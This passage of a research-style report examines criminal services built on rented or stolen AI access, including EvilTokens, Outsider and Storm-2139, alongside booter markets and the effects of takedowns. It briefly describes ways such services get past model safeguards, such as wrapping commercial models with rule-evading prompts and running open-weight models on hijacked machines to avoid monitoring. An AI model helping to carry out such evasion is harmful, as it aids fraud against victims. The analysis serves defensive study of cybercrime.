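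Yet operators control their customers when they want to. An administrator of a dark-web drug market banned three sellers in one evening for listing fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and explained that people were buying it online and passing it off as heroin on the street. A booter provider quoted in the earlier working paper forbade attacks on schools and educational websites. Collier and colleagues distinguish such rules from the copied legal notices that many sites display and ignore. Operators enforce the real rules with bans, and sometimes with blocks built into the software. Some set these rules to avoid police attention, and others because they sincerely disapprove of certain uses.

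The rule about schools is hard to reconcile with the survey respondent's claim that he had no way of telling whether an attack was illegal. A school's website is admittedly easier to recognise than the owner of a particular server, but a real testing service could ask customers to prove that they own the server. If Hutchings and Clayton are right about what customers mostly do, a booter that asked would lose most of its business. After six months of abuse reports, another survey respondent had taken a step towards this by telling customers to get the owners' permission before testing a network.

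### Does dividing the work produce the excuse?

Neither booter study can show that operators had their excuses before they started, because both studied operators already in business. Hutchings and Clayton acknowledge this and say the best test would be to follow people over time. They also suspect that some respondents took part to excuse themselves. About three-quarters of the invited sites gave no answers, and those that did may be the ones that could give the most favourable account of themselves. Collier and colleagues recruited volunteers through English-language booter sites and chat channels and interviewed some of them more than once or in groups, so the eleven sessions may represent fewer than eleven independent accounts.

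Some later criminologists doubt Sykes and Matza's claim that offenders excuse a crime to themselves before committing it. They think it makes little sense to neutralise an act that has not yet happened, and suggest that the excuses help people continue offending rather than start. The disagreement matters less for a subscription business than for a single burglary, because an operator who thinks of his excuse only after the first sale can still use it for all the later ones.

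Some evidence also comes from outside the interviews. A booter's operator writes the site's notice to customers without prompting from researchers, though possibly with the police in mind. The working paper cites a magazine profile of Marcus Hutchins, who ran botnets and a hosting service for criminals before he turned to security work. He recalled feeling at the time that he was still some distance from real cybercrime. That is close to what Sykes and Matza described, but he was recalling it years later and had a reputation to protect.

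Ransomware is a better test of whether dividing the work is enough to produce the excuse, because its operators and affiliates divide it at least as thoroughly as booters do. The security company Orange Cyberdefense found that the most common neutralisation among the extortion groups it studied was denial of injury, the claim that nobody got hurt, rather than blaming one another. *Ransomware crime through the lens of neutralisation theory* (2025) examines nine interviews that journalists and security companies conducted with alleged offenders, and reports that five of them distorted the facts.

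These studies used different material and classifications, and all of them depend on what criminals chose to tell outsiders, so they can't be compared closely. Still, they suggest that the excuse needs more than a division of work. A booter operator can say that his product has a lawful use, because people really do test their servers. Nobody can say that about ransomware, and an operator who takes a share of each ransom can hardly claim that he doesn't know what his customers are doing. The excuse may be most persuasive where somebody else picks the target and the product has a believable ordinary use. In the Mailroom example, the developer of the email-marketing tool and the model provider are both in that position, and the ordinary use is real.

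### Lawful AI developers on the same question

Widder and Nafus (2022) found that people who build AI lawfully give similar explanations. They interviewed 27 AI engineers and researchers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. Nobody suspected the interviewees of a crime, so their answers help separate the effect of divided work from the effect of fearing arrest.

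The study is about modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. A programmer can use a part without knowing how it works inside, and its maker doesn't need to know what it will be used in. This saves a great deal of effort and makes it easy for people to treat the consequences as outside their own work. The interviewees consistently accepted that AI systems could do harm, but thought dealing with it was somebody else's job.

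Whom people held responsible depended on their own place in the production process. One person whose work was far removed from any final product compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a buyer then uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from existing components did not take full responsibility for the framework underneath them, and said that final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use. Like the booter operator who resold other sites' capacity, he could assign responsibility to both his suppliers and his customers. A technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users, which let him ignore some of the social questions.

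Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be a fact, not excusing himself. This supports the idea that divided work can produce the belief without any guilty conscience. The support is modest, because the interviewers asked about harm, which may prompt people to explain why it isn't their responsibility, and they found some participants through personal contacts and referrals. An earlier study of AI developers, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), also found that they left the main responsibility to the user, however responsibly they behaved themselves. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of the conditions under which nobody answers for harm from AI, lists responsibility spread across supply chains as one of them. It cites Widder and Nafus for this, so it isn't wholly independent confirmation.

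Like the booter operators, some of these developers had more control than the general excuse implies. One company cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using its software unethically. Another team removed features that would have made it too easy to turn a face-detection program into one that identifies people. Anyone with the skill could still train such a program, but it would take more work. The virtual-reality company chose which customers to sell to.

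Widder and Nafus therefore suggest that developers ask what their product makes easier or harder, rather than whether they have full control. By that standard, a booter's ban on attacking schools is the same kind of measure as removing the face-recognition features, though the booter still makes every other attack easier.

### Where the comparison fails

Developers of general AI tools and booter operators both say that the customer decides what to do with what they sell. The claim is less true for booter operators, because customers who choose crime make up most of their business, while for the developers such customers are an exception.

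They also differ in what they can see. Someone who publishes a framework for download may never learn who uses it, but a booter operator runs the service, receives the customer's instructions and often keeps a record of them. Most of a model provider's customers are honest, as with the framework, but the provider controls the machines the model runs on, so every request passes through them, as with the booter. In the theft from the building firm, the message to the bookkeeper was on the provider's system before it reached her. It may have looked like any other business email, and the provider may have had no good reason to read it. But the provider's ignorance depends partly on what it chooses to look for, a choice that the publisher of a downloaded framework doesn't have.

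The harms that Widder and Nafus's interviewees discussed were different too. They talked mostly about bias, privacy, surveillance and military use, and little about customers who set out to steal. The study appeared in 2022, when renting a general-purpose language model was much less common than it is now, and it offers little evidence about how people at today's model providers think about fraud.

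Widder and Nafus interviewed individual workers, most of whom did not decide what their employers sold or to whom. One said he did no ethics work because nobody had given him time for it. Another found out only from an announcement that his company had cancelled two large contracts on ethical grounds. An engineer can truthfully say that preventing misuse is not his job, but his company can't say the same because it decides what each job includes.

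## Which AI services have been rented for crime, and who did what in each?

Mailroom is invented, but companies and police have acted against real services like it. Three of them relied on AI models from large, lawful companies. The operators of EvilTokens built such models into their product. The sellers of Outsider, a phishing service that the FBI disrupted in an operation called Ghost Hook, allegedly taught buyers to use a model themselves. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold access to models through other people's accounts.

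### EvilTokens

EvilTokens gave its customers control of strangers' Microsoft email accounts and then helped them decide whom to defraud. According to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*, EvilTokens launched in February 2026 and ran until September. On 15 September, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 of its websites under a US court order. By then, investigators had linked it to more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, and Microsoft said about 1,000 criminals had used it.

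EvilTokens customers signed up on Telegram and paid $1,500 to join, plus a recurring fee of $500. They got phishing pages, a dashboard, customer support and a chatbot that searched a stolen inbox for opportunities. The chatbot could pick out the people who approved payments, suggest whom to impersonate and draft the message. According to Microsoft, as reported in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026), criminals used to spend days or weeks going through an inbox, and EvilTokens reduced most of this work to minutes. Customers of earlier phishing services often had to combine several suppliers. Microsoft (2026) describes criminals who rented cheap virtual computers from RedVDS to run phishing campaigns with another service, Tycoon 2FA.

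Microsoft would tell Greig only that EvilTokens drew on several AI models and that OpenAI had helped with the takedown. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, gives more detail, citing the security firm Sekoia. EvilTokens used Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, to judge how much money an inbox might yield, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to translate emails. Groq, a company that rents out access to such open-weight models, ran the Llama models.

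An open-weight model can therefore still have a provider. Meta had no account to close, but Groq did, because it ran the models on its own machines. OpenAI would have had trouble spotting the misuse from the content alone, because the emails that EvilTokens translated were mostly real business correspondence. A pattern across thousands of requests might have revealed it, such as one account translating the mail of many unrelated firms.

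The hosts had clearer warnings. In early March 2026 the security company Huntress saw a surge of phishing from servers at Railway, a cloud host that helps people who can't code put up websites. CyberScoop's *An AI-powered phishing campaign has compromised hundreds of organizations* reports that Huntress found 344 victims among its customers. Railway said that Huntress first contacted it on 6 March about one internet address and three domains, and that Railway banned the accounts and blocked the domains. Huntress was still seeing more than 50 compromised accounts a day when the article appeared. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Eviltokens* (2026), an interview with Huntress, connects this campaign to EvilTokens.

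A Railway engineer explained that the company's fraud checks look for links between accounts, such as the same credit card used repeatedly, and that a campaign without such links gets further than Railway would like. Stricter enforcement can also disrupt service, as in February, when an adjustment to the automatic system had caused an outage for Railway's customers. Like the lawful hosts that supplied MaxiDed, Railway could act on particular accounts but could not see the whole business behind them. Cloudflare, another large internet company, was in a similar position. Sekoia found about 500 EvilTokens domains on its service, and Cloudflare later joined the takedown.

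Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, reports that the operators collected about $1.1 million in cryptocurrency from more than 700 addresses between October 2025 and June 2026. The first payments came four months before the launch date that Microsoft gives, so the operators may have sold an earlier version or a different product. Roberts quotes an investigator at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase who put the price at $100 to $300 a month, while Kapko, Greig and Cisco Talos all give $1,500 to join plus $500. Both could be right if the operators sold parts of the service separately, and Cisco Talos mentions one add-on at $500 for lifetime access. The takings are a little low for the higher price, since 1,000 customers paying only the joining fee would have brought in $1.5 million. But Coinbase's tracing stopped in June, and some customers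 may have joined later.

Nobody knows how much the customers stole. Microsoft could link only 13 FBI complaints to EvilTokens, with losses totalling about $1.7 million, or roughly $130,000 each. Microsoft calls this estimate conservative, which is surely right, because customers would hardly have paid the operators $1.1 million to make so little. Not all 10,000 organisations necessarily lost money, since getting into an inbox is only the first step in a fraud.

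On 18 September London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud. Roberts dates the arrests to 11 September, but Greig and Kapko give 18 September. Police released both men on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft's court filings, still under seal when Kapko wrote, refer to five more unidentified people, some support staff and some users. The public record so far accounts for at most a handful of the roughly 1,000 people who chose the victims.

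### Operation Ghost Hook

Outsider was based in China and had sold phishing kits and hosting since July 2023, according to the FBI statement reported by CyberScoop. Its customers posed as well-known brands to get people's card details. The service cost $88 a week, according to James (2026) in *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*. The FBI and Google took action against it in June 2026.

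In a court complaint against the network, Google alleged that the sellers gave buyers tutorials on using its own model, Gemini, to generate scam sites. If so, the model was not part of what Outsider sold. Buyers who followed a tutorial would have used Gemini themselves, so Google would have dealt directly with the people about to commit fraud, whereas Mailroom's model provider never deals with the thief. But a provider has less to notice when a buyer asks for one web page than when a service sends it thousands of stolen emails.

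Estimates of the damage differ widely. Expert Insights' *Google And FBI Disrupt China-Based Phishing Service Behind A Million Scam URLs* reports that Google spoke of losses in the millions, while the FBI linked the operation to about 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion, or about $490 a card. US sentencing guidelines have long set a minimum assumed loss of $500 per stolen card, so the FBI may have multiplied the number of cards by a standard amount instead of adding up victims' losses. If so, the $1.9 billion reflects how many cards were exposed, and the actual thefts could be much smaller.

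Google also reported that 2.5 million scam texts reached Android users in two weeks of May, and that users flagged 55,000 of them, or about one in 45. None of these numbers separates sites made with Gemini from sites made with the kit's ordinary templates. The FBI's $1.9 billion total also goes back to 2023, and the reports don't establish when the tutorials began, so that total shouldn't be treated as the cost of AI-assisted crime.

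The FBI seized several domains of the group's main administrative servers, thousands of domains registered through US companies, a Shopify storefront and about $100,000 from payment wallets, which is less than three cents for each owner of a stolen card. The FBI also used one of Outsider's Telegram bots to get information about its customers. That information may matter more in the long run, because it gives the police a way to reach customers, who seldom expect to be caught.

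### Storm-2139

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Two months later it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted them and sold access at various price levels, and users. The network got into AI services with login details that customers had left exposed online, then resold the access with instructions for making content that the services prohibit. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* identifies the service as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, and alleges that the output included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

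The Storm-2139 case involves a party that Mailroom doesn't, the holder of the misused account. The holder was a real customer that had given Microsoft its details, so Microsoft's records would have pointed to an organisation that had nothing to do with the images, though the customer may have been careless with a password. Stricter identity checks would not have helped much, because someone else was using the customer's account.

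The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on and, in January 2025, unsealed the filings. Members began guessing who the unnamed defendants were. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others in the group, and some people on the network's channels posted the lawyers' personal details. One writer claimed in an email that a rival's service had more than 3,500 users, but had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Like the booter operators, these people readily blamed others in the chain, but they were facing a lawsuit, so their emails are poor evidence of what they believed beforehand.

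Microsoft had also identified two members in Illinois and Florida. It withheld their names to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. The civil suit let Microsoft act quickly against people in several countries, but the suit was over the misuse of Microsoft's own systems, and the celebrities in the images were not parties to it.

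### Who filled each role

| Role | EvilTokens | Outsider | Storm-2139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Several, including Llama (run by Groq) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini | Google's Gemini, allegedly | Models in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service |
| Tool | Phishing pages and a chatbot for searching inboxes | Phishing kits, allegedly with tutorials on using Gemini | Software for using other people's accounts |
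| Operator | Allegedly two men living in Britain | A group based in China | Creators and providers in several countries |
| Host | Railway, Cloudflare and others | Outsider itself, using domains from US companies | Microsoft for the models; a website for the network |
| Payment | Cryptocurrency; about $1.1 million traced | Payment wallets; a Shopify storefront | Different prices for different levels of access |
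| Customer | About 1,000 people committing email fraud | People stealing card details | People making prohibited images |
| Who answered for it | Two men arrested and bailed | Group lost domains and about $100,000; Google sued | Four people sued by name; network lost a website |

In each case the police or the courts pursued the operators first, and the companies that supplied the models acted as accusers or helpers. Google and Microsoft sued, and OpenAI helped Microsoft. The companies took these roles partly because they held much of the evidence and were victims too, in the sense that criminals broke their rules and used their brands or systems. This position gives a company some influence over how a case is described, and it is unlikely to dwell on what it could have noticed earlier.

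### Three ways to get hold of a model

Criminal services have three main sources for the AI they use, and each leaves a different company able to stop it.

The simplest way to rent AI for crime is through an ordinary account, which the criminal or a supplier opens and then misuses. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes software firms whose products scammers use. One firm, KT, sells a translation tool that combines four AI services and covers more than 100 languages. The tool also includes a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that can play a role and take in knowledge about a particular industry. Another firm, 007TG, sells a program that handles conversations on 15 platforms at once, replies automatically, and lets one scammer pass a target to the next.

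These firms are the closest real equivalent to Mailroom's developer. Honest sales teams also need translation and automatic replies, and they pass customers to colleagues every day. C4ADS says only that the chatbot "likely" helps scammers deceive people. The features alone can't show whether a firm knows who its buyers are, so it was sensible for C4ADS to examine the firms' marketing, source code and corporate networks. The company that supplies the model sees only a software firm with many users.

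Storm-2139 used the second source, stolen or resold access, and this trade has grown since. Security companies call the theft of paid AI access LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMjacking* (2026), published in November, covers victims' bills and the underground market for their login details. According to David's summary of its figures in *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and some bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, also reports the $1 million figure.

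A reseller that doesn't pay for the AI can sell it very cheaply. Jet Night, a service that Google believes runs on stolen access, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. At that price, it would take a month's fees from about 1,700 subscribers to cover a victim's bill for one bad day. Techzine mentions an earlier campaign that resold access at 40 to 60 per cent below the retail price. It also reports from Google's research that the average price of a stolen or resold account doubled in 2026. The price may have risen because more people want such accounts or because providers have become better at closing them.

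Some of Jet Night's customers may not know that anything is wrong. David's article warns ordinary users who are tempted by cheap deals. If customers use the service for homework, Jet Night is selling stolen goods rather than crime as a service. If they use it to write scam messages, the account holder pays for computing used in fraud, and the provider's records lead to the account holder. Only the reseller is in a position to know who the users are.

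The third source is an open-weight model sold under a criminal brand. The first well-known example, WormGPT, appeared in 2023 and reportedly used the open-weight model GPT-J. Krebs on Security (2023) traced it to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. WormGPT was advertised as having none of the usual restrictions, but its creator, like some booter operators before him, began adding his own when customers tried to use it for ransomware and phishing.

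Many imitators followed, including Evil-GPT, a $10 chatbot marketed in 2023. Its name has become a general term for criminal AI aimed at beginners, according to Barracuda's *Evil-GPT* (2025). Xanthorox, which appeared in 2025, was advertised as a tool for cybercrime, although its developer had a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* suggests that the greater worry is how easily anyone could build and sell something similar.

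Rapid7, a security company, found that most AI services sold under criminal names in early 2026 did not seem to rely on models that criminals had built. Some adapted an open-weight model, and others put a new interface on a commercial one, with prompts meant to get around its rules. Barracuda, another security company, reported that purpose-built criminal chatbots were declining because they worked less well than general models, and that attackers had moved to mainstream products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

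Who can intervene depends on how the service gets its model. When a service secretly passes requests to a commercial model, the model's provider can close the account if it recognises the pattern. If the service runs an open-weight model itself, the host has to intervene instead. Techzine describes a China-linked group that ran open-weight models on computers it had broken into, which kept its requests away from any AI company's monitoring. The owner of those computers was a victim who unknowingly supplied the group with computing power.

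### How much does the AI add?

Phishing services such as BulletProofLink let unskilled people commit fraud long before these services used AI. The supplier of an AI model is less responsible for such crimes if they would have been almost as easy without the model.

Studies of criminal forums have mostly found that AI has had modest effects. Dupont and colleagues (2026) analysed 163 conversations from 21 forums, held between January and July 2025. Participants were curious about both ordinary AI tools and those made for crime, but doubted how well the tools worked and worried about their own security. The security worry makes sense because a commercial model provider can record everything a criminal asks. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, published in March 2026, also found modest effects, with most of the benefit going to people who were already skilled.

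An earlier study by Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University tested criminal AI services by examining the malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites they produced. *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of that work, reports that the services were generally not very effective. It adds that a service may not need a high success rate to make money, as with phishing in general, where a few replies can pay for thousands of messages.

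Forum studies are better evidence of what people say than of what they do. A fraudster making good money from an AI tool has little reason to post about it, and those who complain may be the ones who couldn't get it to work. The studies also become outdated quickly. The conversations Dupont and colleagues collected ended seven months before EvilTokens launched, and models have improved a great deal since. Even so, these researchers had no product to sell, and they studied doubters as well as enthusiasts.

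In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers. The November edition, which covers Gemini and other companies' tools, states in its title that attacks using AI agents have crossed "a significant threshold". In Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), Huntress presents some of the first evidence that prominent criminal groups have combined generative AI with automated workflows to run phishing on a larger scale. Huntress's chief executive said that people no longer need to be systems engineers to run such an operation.

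Google is unusually well placed to see both ends of an attack. It can see some of what attackers ask Gemini to do, and its security consultancy, Mandiant, investigates break-ins at clients. Because Google goes looking for cases, its collection can show that a new kind of attack exists, and perhaps that it is becoming more common, but not what share of all attacks it makes up. Google and Huntress also both sell security services, so a growing threat is good for their businesses. That is no reason to dismiss their examples, many of which other companies have confirmed, but their descriptions of how serious the threat is call for caution.

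Huntress has the opposite limitation. It watches its customers' accounts, so it can count how many people a phishing message fooled, but it has to infer whether AI wrote the message. In the Railway campaign, its researchers suspected AI because no two emails or domains were the same. Huntress also says it stopped the attackers from going further in every case it saw, so its data can't show how much money the AI would have helped to steal.

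Complaints to police reveal only a small part of a service's use, because most victims of online fraud never complain and those who do seldom know what software the thief used. The EvilTokens case had only 13 complaints. Seized records are much more useful, as MaxiDed's database showed. The devices seized in London could eventually reveal how often EvilTokens customers used the chatbot and whether those who used it stole more.

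Until then, Microsoft's public figures allow a rough guess at what the AI contributed. If about 1,000 customers got into about 12,000 inboxes, the average customer had 12. Microsoft says that going through each one by hand would have taken days or weeks. At three days each, 12 inboxes would have taken about five weeks of the seven months that the service ran. The AI would have saved the average customer a good deal of tedious reading, but most could have managed without it. However, a customer with several hundred inboxes could not have read them all, and if a few such customers committed most of the fraud, the AI may have been essential to it.

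The forum studies and the company reports also conflict less than they seem to. If AI mostly helps people with skills, it is likely to help the operators of criminal services. Investigators found that EvilTokens' developers had written much of the service with AI. They could then rent it to customers with no skills, who might never have got anything useful out of a chatbot on their own. A study can therefore correctly find that AI does little to make beginners into capable criminals, even while beginners rent tools that more capable people have built with it. The same reasoning applies to running the business, because a service such as EvilTokens handles much of the administration for its customers.

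The most useful evidence for judging the model providers' responsibility would be their records of what EvilTokens sent them. These would show whether the requests looked like ordinary business email, whether any set off a warning, and how long the accounts stayed open afterwards. Microsoft declined to name the other AI platforms involved, so outsiders don't yet know all the companies that hold these records.

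## What happened when police and companies shut down shared services?

When Microsoft seized the websites of EvilTokens, about 1,000 fraudsters lost their supplier on the same day. Police could hardly have found and arrested them one at a time, which is the main argument for acting against a service that many criminals share. But a shutdown achieves little if the service returns within a week or its customers move to a competitor. Booters offer the best evidence on how often that happens, because researchers can count their attacks from outside.

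### Booters from 2016 to 2019

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used two counts of attacks. One came from decoy machines that booters mistake for useful equipment, which had been recording attempted attacks since 2014. The other came from the running totals that many booters advertise on their websites. An operator could invent his total, but both counts fell sharply at the same times, and the booters' figures passed statistical tests that made-up numbers would probably fail.

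The researchers then estimated how many attacks to expect in each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the market's growth and for the seasons. In five periods the decoys recorded far fewer attacks than expected, and each period began close to a police action, a court case or the closure of a forum section. The last column of the table gives the size of each fall multiplied by its length, so 3.9 means the fall amounted to about as many attacks as the researchers expected in 3.9 ordinary weeks.

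| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over vDOS, a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

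By this rough measure, the most effective event was Hack Forums closing the section where booters advertised, after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. This involved no seizure, and the booters could keep operating, but they lost the place where customers found and compared them.

An FBI operation in December 2018 took seven working booters offline at once and included three arrests. It closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market, which eventually recovered. Closing Webstresser, the biggest booter of its day, did much less. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled afterwards, probably because users were retaliating against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

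Collier and colleagues don't attribute the large Mirai drop to the sentences, because it varied a lot between countries and other events were unsettling the market at the time. For every result in the table, they looked for unusual drops first and then for events that might explain them. With so many arrests and court cases to choose from, a drop could match one by chance.

A British advertising campaign gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because it had something like a control group. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning that these attacks were illegal. Only people in Britain who searched for booters saw them. Attacks on British targets stopped rising, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Growth in attacks on British targets resumed a few months after the campaign ended. The campaign cost only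 a few thousand pounds. It may have worked because many customers had believed that using a booter was more or less legal. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues later interviewed police officers and booter operators. In *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), they argue that arrests work poorly against this market because operators, customers and servers are in different countries. Seizures and adverts avoid this problem, but the police needed help from the lawful companies that run the internet's infrastructure to carry them out.

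### A takedown that victims may not have noticed

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that the seizures of December 2018 had no measurable benefit for victims. The researchers examined traffic at a large internet exchange, where networks connect to one another, and at two network companies. To learn what attack traffic looks like, they had bought attacks on their own equipment from four booters.

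After the seizures, much less traffic went to the outside machines that booters misuse to strengthen their attacks. For one type of machine, it fell by more than three quarters. But neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. The seizures had closed the websites where customers placed orders, but the machines used in the attacks stayed online for others to misuse. Three days later, one booter was attracting visitors at a new address that had been registered six months earlier and left unused. The researchers' old login still worked there.

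Collier and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because Kopp's team compared the weeks before and after the seizures without allowing for the season. Attacks tend to rise during school holidays, so a steady number of attacks in December could conceal a real reduction. Kopp's team also excluded attacks below one gigabit per second to avoid false alarms, and the cheaper attacks they had bought averaged only about 1.4, so they may have missed a fall in small attacks on people playing games at home.

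### The larger takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, in a campaign with the British and Dutch police. Prosecutors charged six people in the United States, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old in Britain. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, had unusually good data on what followed, because some of them had helped the police test and rank the booters beforehand. The researchers also hosted the notice shown on the seized sites, so they could log attempted visits.

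Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept their old name and changed only the ending, for example from .com to .net. Their operators gave subscribers extra days to make up for the interruption. But visits to the new addresses were still 80 to 90 per cent below the earlier level. Two operators said they were giving up and tried to sell their domains and code or find freelance work.

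Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent and were back to normal after about six weeks. In the table's terms, that is one to two and a half weeks of attacks avoided, less than the FBI seems to have achieved in 2018 by seizing fewer than a third as many domains. The true effect may be smaller, because two of the four attack datasets also show a significant dip at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

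On 5 May 2023 the police seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized in December. All 11 returned, typically in under two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed. The operators had learned from the first seizure. Booters seized twice now took a median of one hour to go from registering a new domain to running a working site, and a smaller share of the seized domains were registered in the United States than in December.

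Attacks recovered even though the returning booters had few visitors. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, had survived both operations, but Vu and colleagues found that they did not absorb the lost customers. The researchers attribute the recovery to small new booters. Police had left at least one booter alone because its servers and domains were all outside the United States.

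The December seizures also disrupted the reselling of attacks between booters. Automatic orders from other programs kept arriving at the closed sites, and 97 per cent of them went to ten booters. The number of orders fell by about 80 per cent in a week, but some programs continued to send them for months, apparently because nobody had noticed that the supplier was gone.

The police also tried to make customers suspicious of the whole market. The NCA set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. Claims that booters are legal, or that the police ignore them, were much less common in forum posts from this period than five years earlier. That change may last longer than the fall in attacks, although people who post on forums may not be typical customers.

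### Cutting off the money

Booter operators replaced their domains in hours because domains are cheap and many companies sell them. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues had looked for something harder to replace in the businesses that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software through spam email. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, identified the business behind each site, and placed more than a hundred orders to see which banks received the money.

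Three banks handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. One company had also registered almost 40 per cent of the domains, but the banks took longer to replace. A new domain cost under a dollar, and a seller could rent a server for as little as $30 a month or use hijacked computers. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks and required checks by the bank, the card network and a payment processor. Sellers could instead use a middleman's account, but that still took at least five days to arrange, and the middleman held back part of the money in case of trouble.

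Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after their study. Many sellers still used the same bank. Most of those that had moved used other banks already on the researchers' list, and only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that American banks refuse to pay these few banks for certain kinds of goods, but they didn't test the proposal. They also assumed that each seller used the same bank for all its sites, which their orders supported with two exceptions.

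PayPal took similar action against booters, closing accounts linked to them. Krebs on Security (2015) reported on research into three booters with over 6,000 subscribers between them, most of whom preferred to pay through PayPal. After the closures, many operators began accepting Bitcoin. In *Booted* (2017), Brunt, Pandey and McCoy used leaked records to trace the effect on vDOS, a booter that had launched 915,000 attacks and earned over $597,000 in two years. According to their figures in Krebs on Security (2017), its monthly revenue peaked at more than $42,000 just before PayPal acted and had dropped to just over $20,000 by its last full month.

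Only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, also used the vDOS records and found such customers unlikely to switch. Presumably most people who wanted to knock a rival out of a game didn't want to learn about cryptocurrency. vDOS survived because it cost very little to run, and ended only when police in Israel arrested two men in September 2016. The records can't show how many of the lost customers went to another booter, so they measure the harm to vDOS better than the benefit to victims.

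Payment companies had power over spammers and booters because the people paying were ordinary shoppers and teenagers. A fraud service's customers are criminals themselves and will put up with more inconvenience. EvilTokens charged in cryptocurrency from the start, so PayPal and the card networks had no accounts to close.

### Sanctions on hosts

Governments have tried to isolate bulletproof hosts by forbidding others to deal with them. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that they accused of supplying LockBit's affiliates. The United States sanctioned Aeza, another Russian host, in July, and all three governments sanctioned a third, Media Land, in November. American sanctions freeze any property the target has in the United States and prohibit Americans from doing business with it.

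Sanctions matter for responsibility because they put a duty on lawful suppliers. A network company that unknowingly carries a criminal host's traffic may have done nothing wrong, but once the sanctions are announced, it can check its customers against the host's name and faces penalties if it continues. Because sanctions rely on names, they are easy to evade. In November the US Treasury also sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it described as a front for Aeza. A reseller such as MaxiDed would be even harder to isolate, because the hosts that supplied it never saw its name.

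### Suing people whose names nobody knows

Microsoft usually goes to court instead of waiting for a government to act, and has filed around 40 such cases since 2008. American courts let a company sue people it cannot identify by listing them as "John Doe" and describing them by their email addresses and websites. The company asks a judge to keep the case secret at first and to grant an emergency order without hearing the other side, because a warning would let the operators move their operation. It must show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money couldn't repair. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it.

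The company then takes the order to businesses that the operators depend on, such as those that manage domain names, and those businesses hand over the sites or switch them off. This works even if nobody has found the operators. Afterwards the court unseals the case, and the company tries to notify the defendants, often by email or by publishing a notice. The defendants seldom appear, so the company can ask for a default judgment and a permanent order.

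An American court order has limited force abroad, so Microsoft combines it with other measures. In January 2026 it acted against RedVDS, which rented out virtual computers for $24 a month. Euronews' *European schools and businesses hit as Microsoft disrupts global cybercrime subscription service* reports that Microsoft filed cases in Florida and, for the first time, in Britain, while German authorities moved to seize the main server. Later that year a New York court let Microsoft seize 330 domains belonging to the phishing service Tycoon 2FA. According to Microsoft's *Defending the gates*, police in six European countries also seized equipment, and Cloudflare removed parts of the service that the American court couldn't reach.

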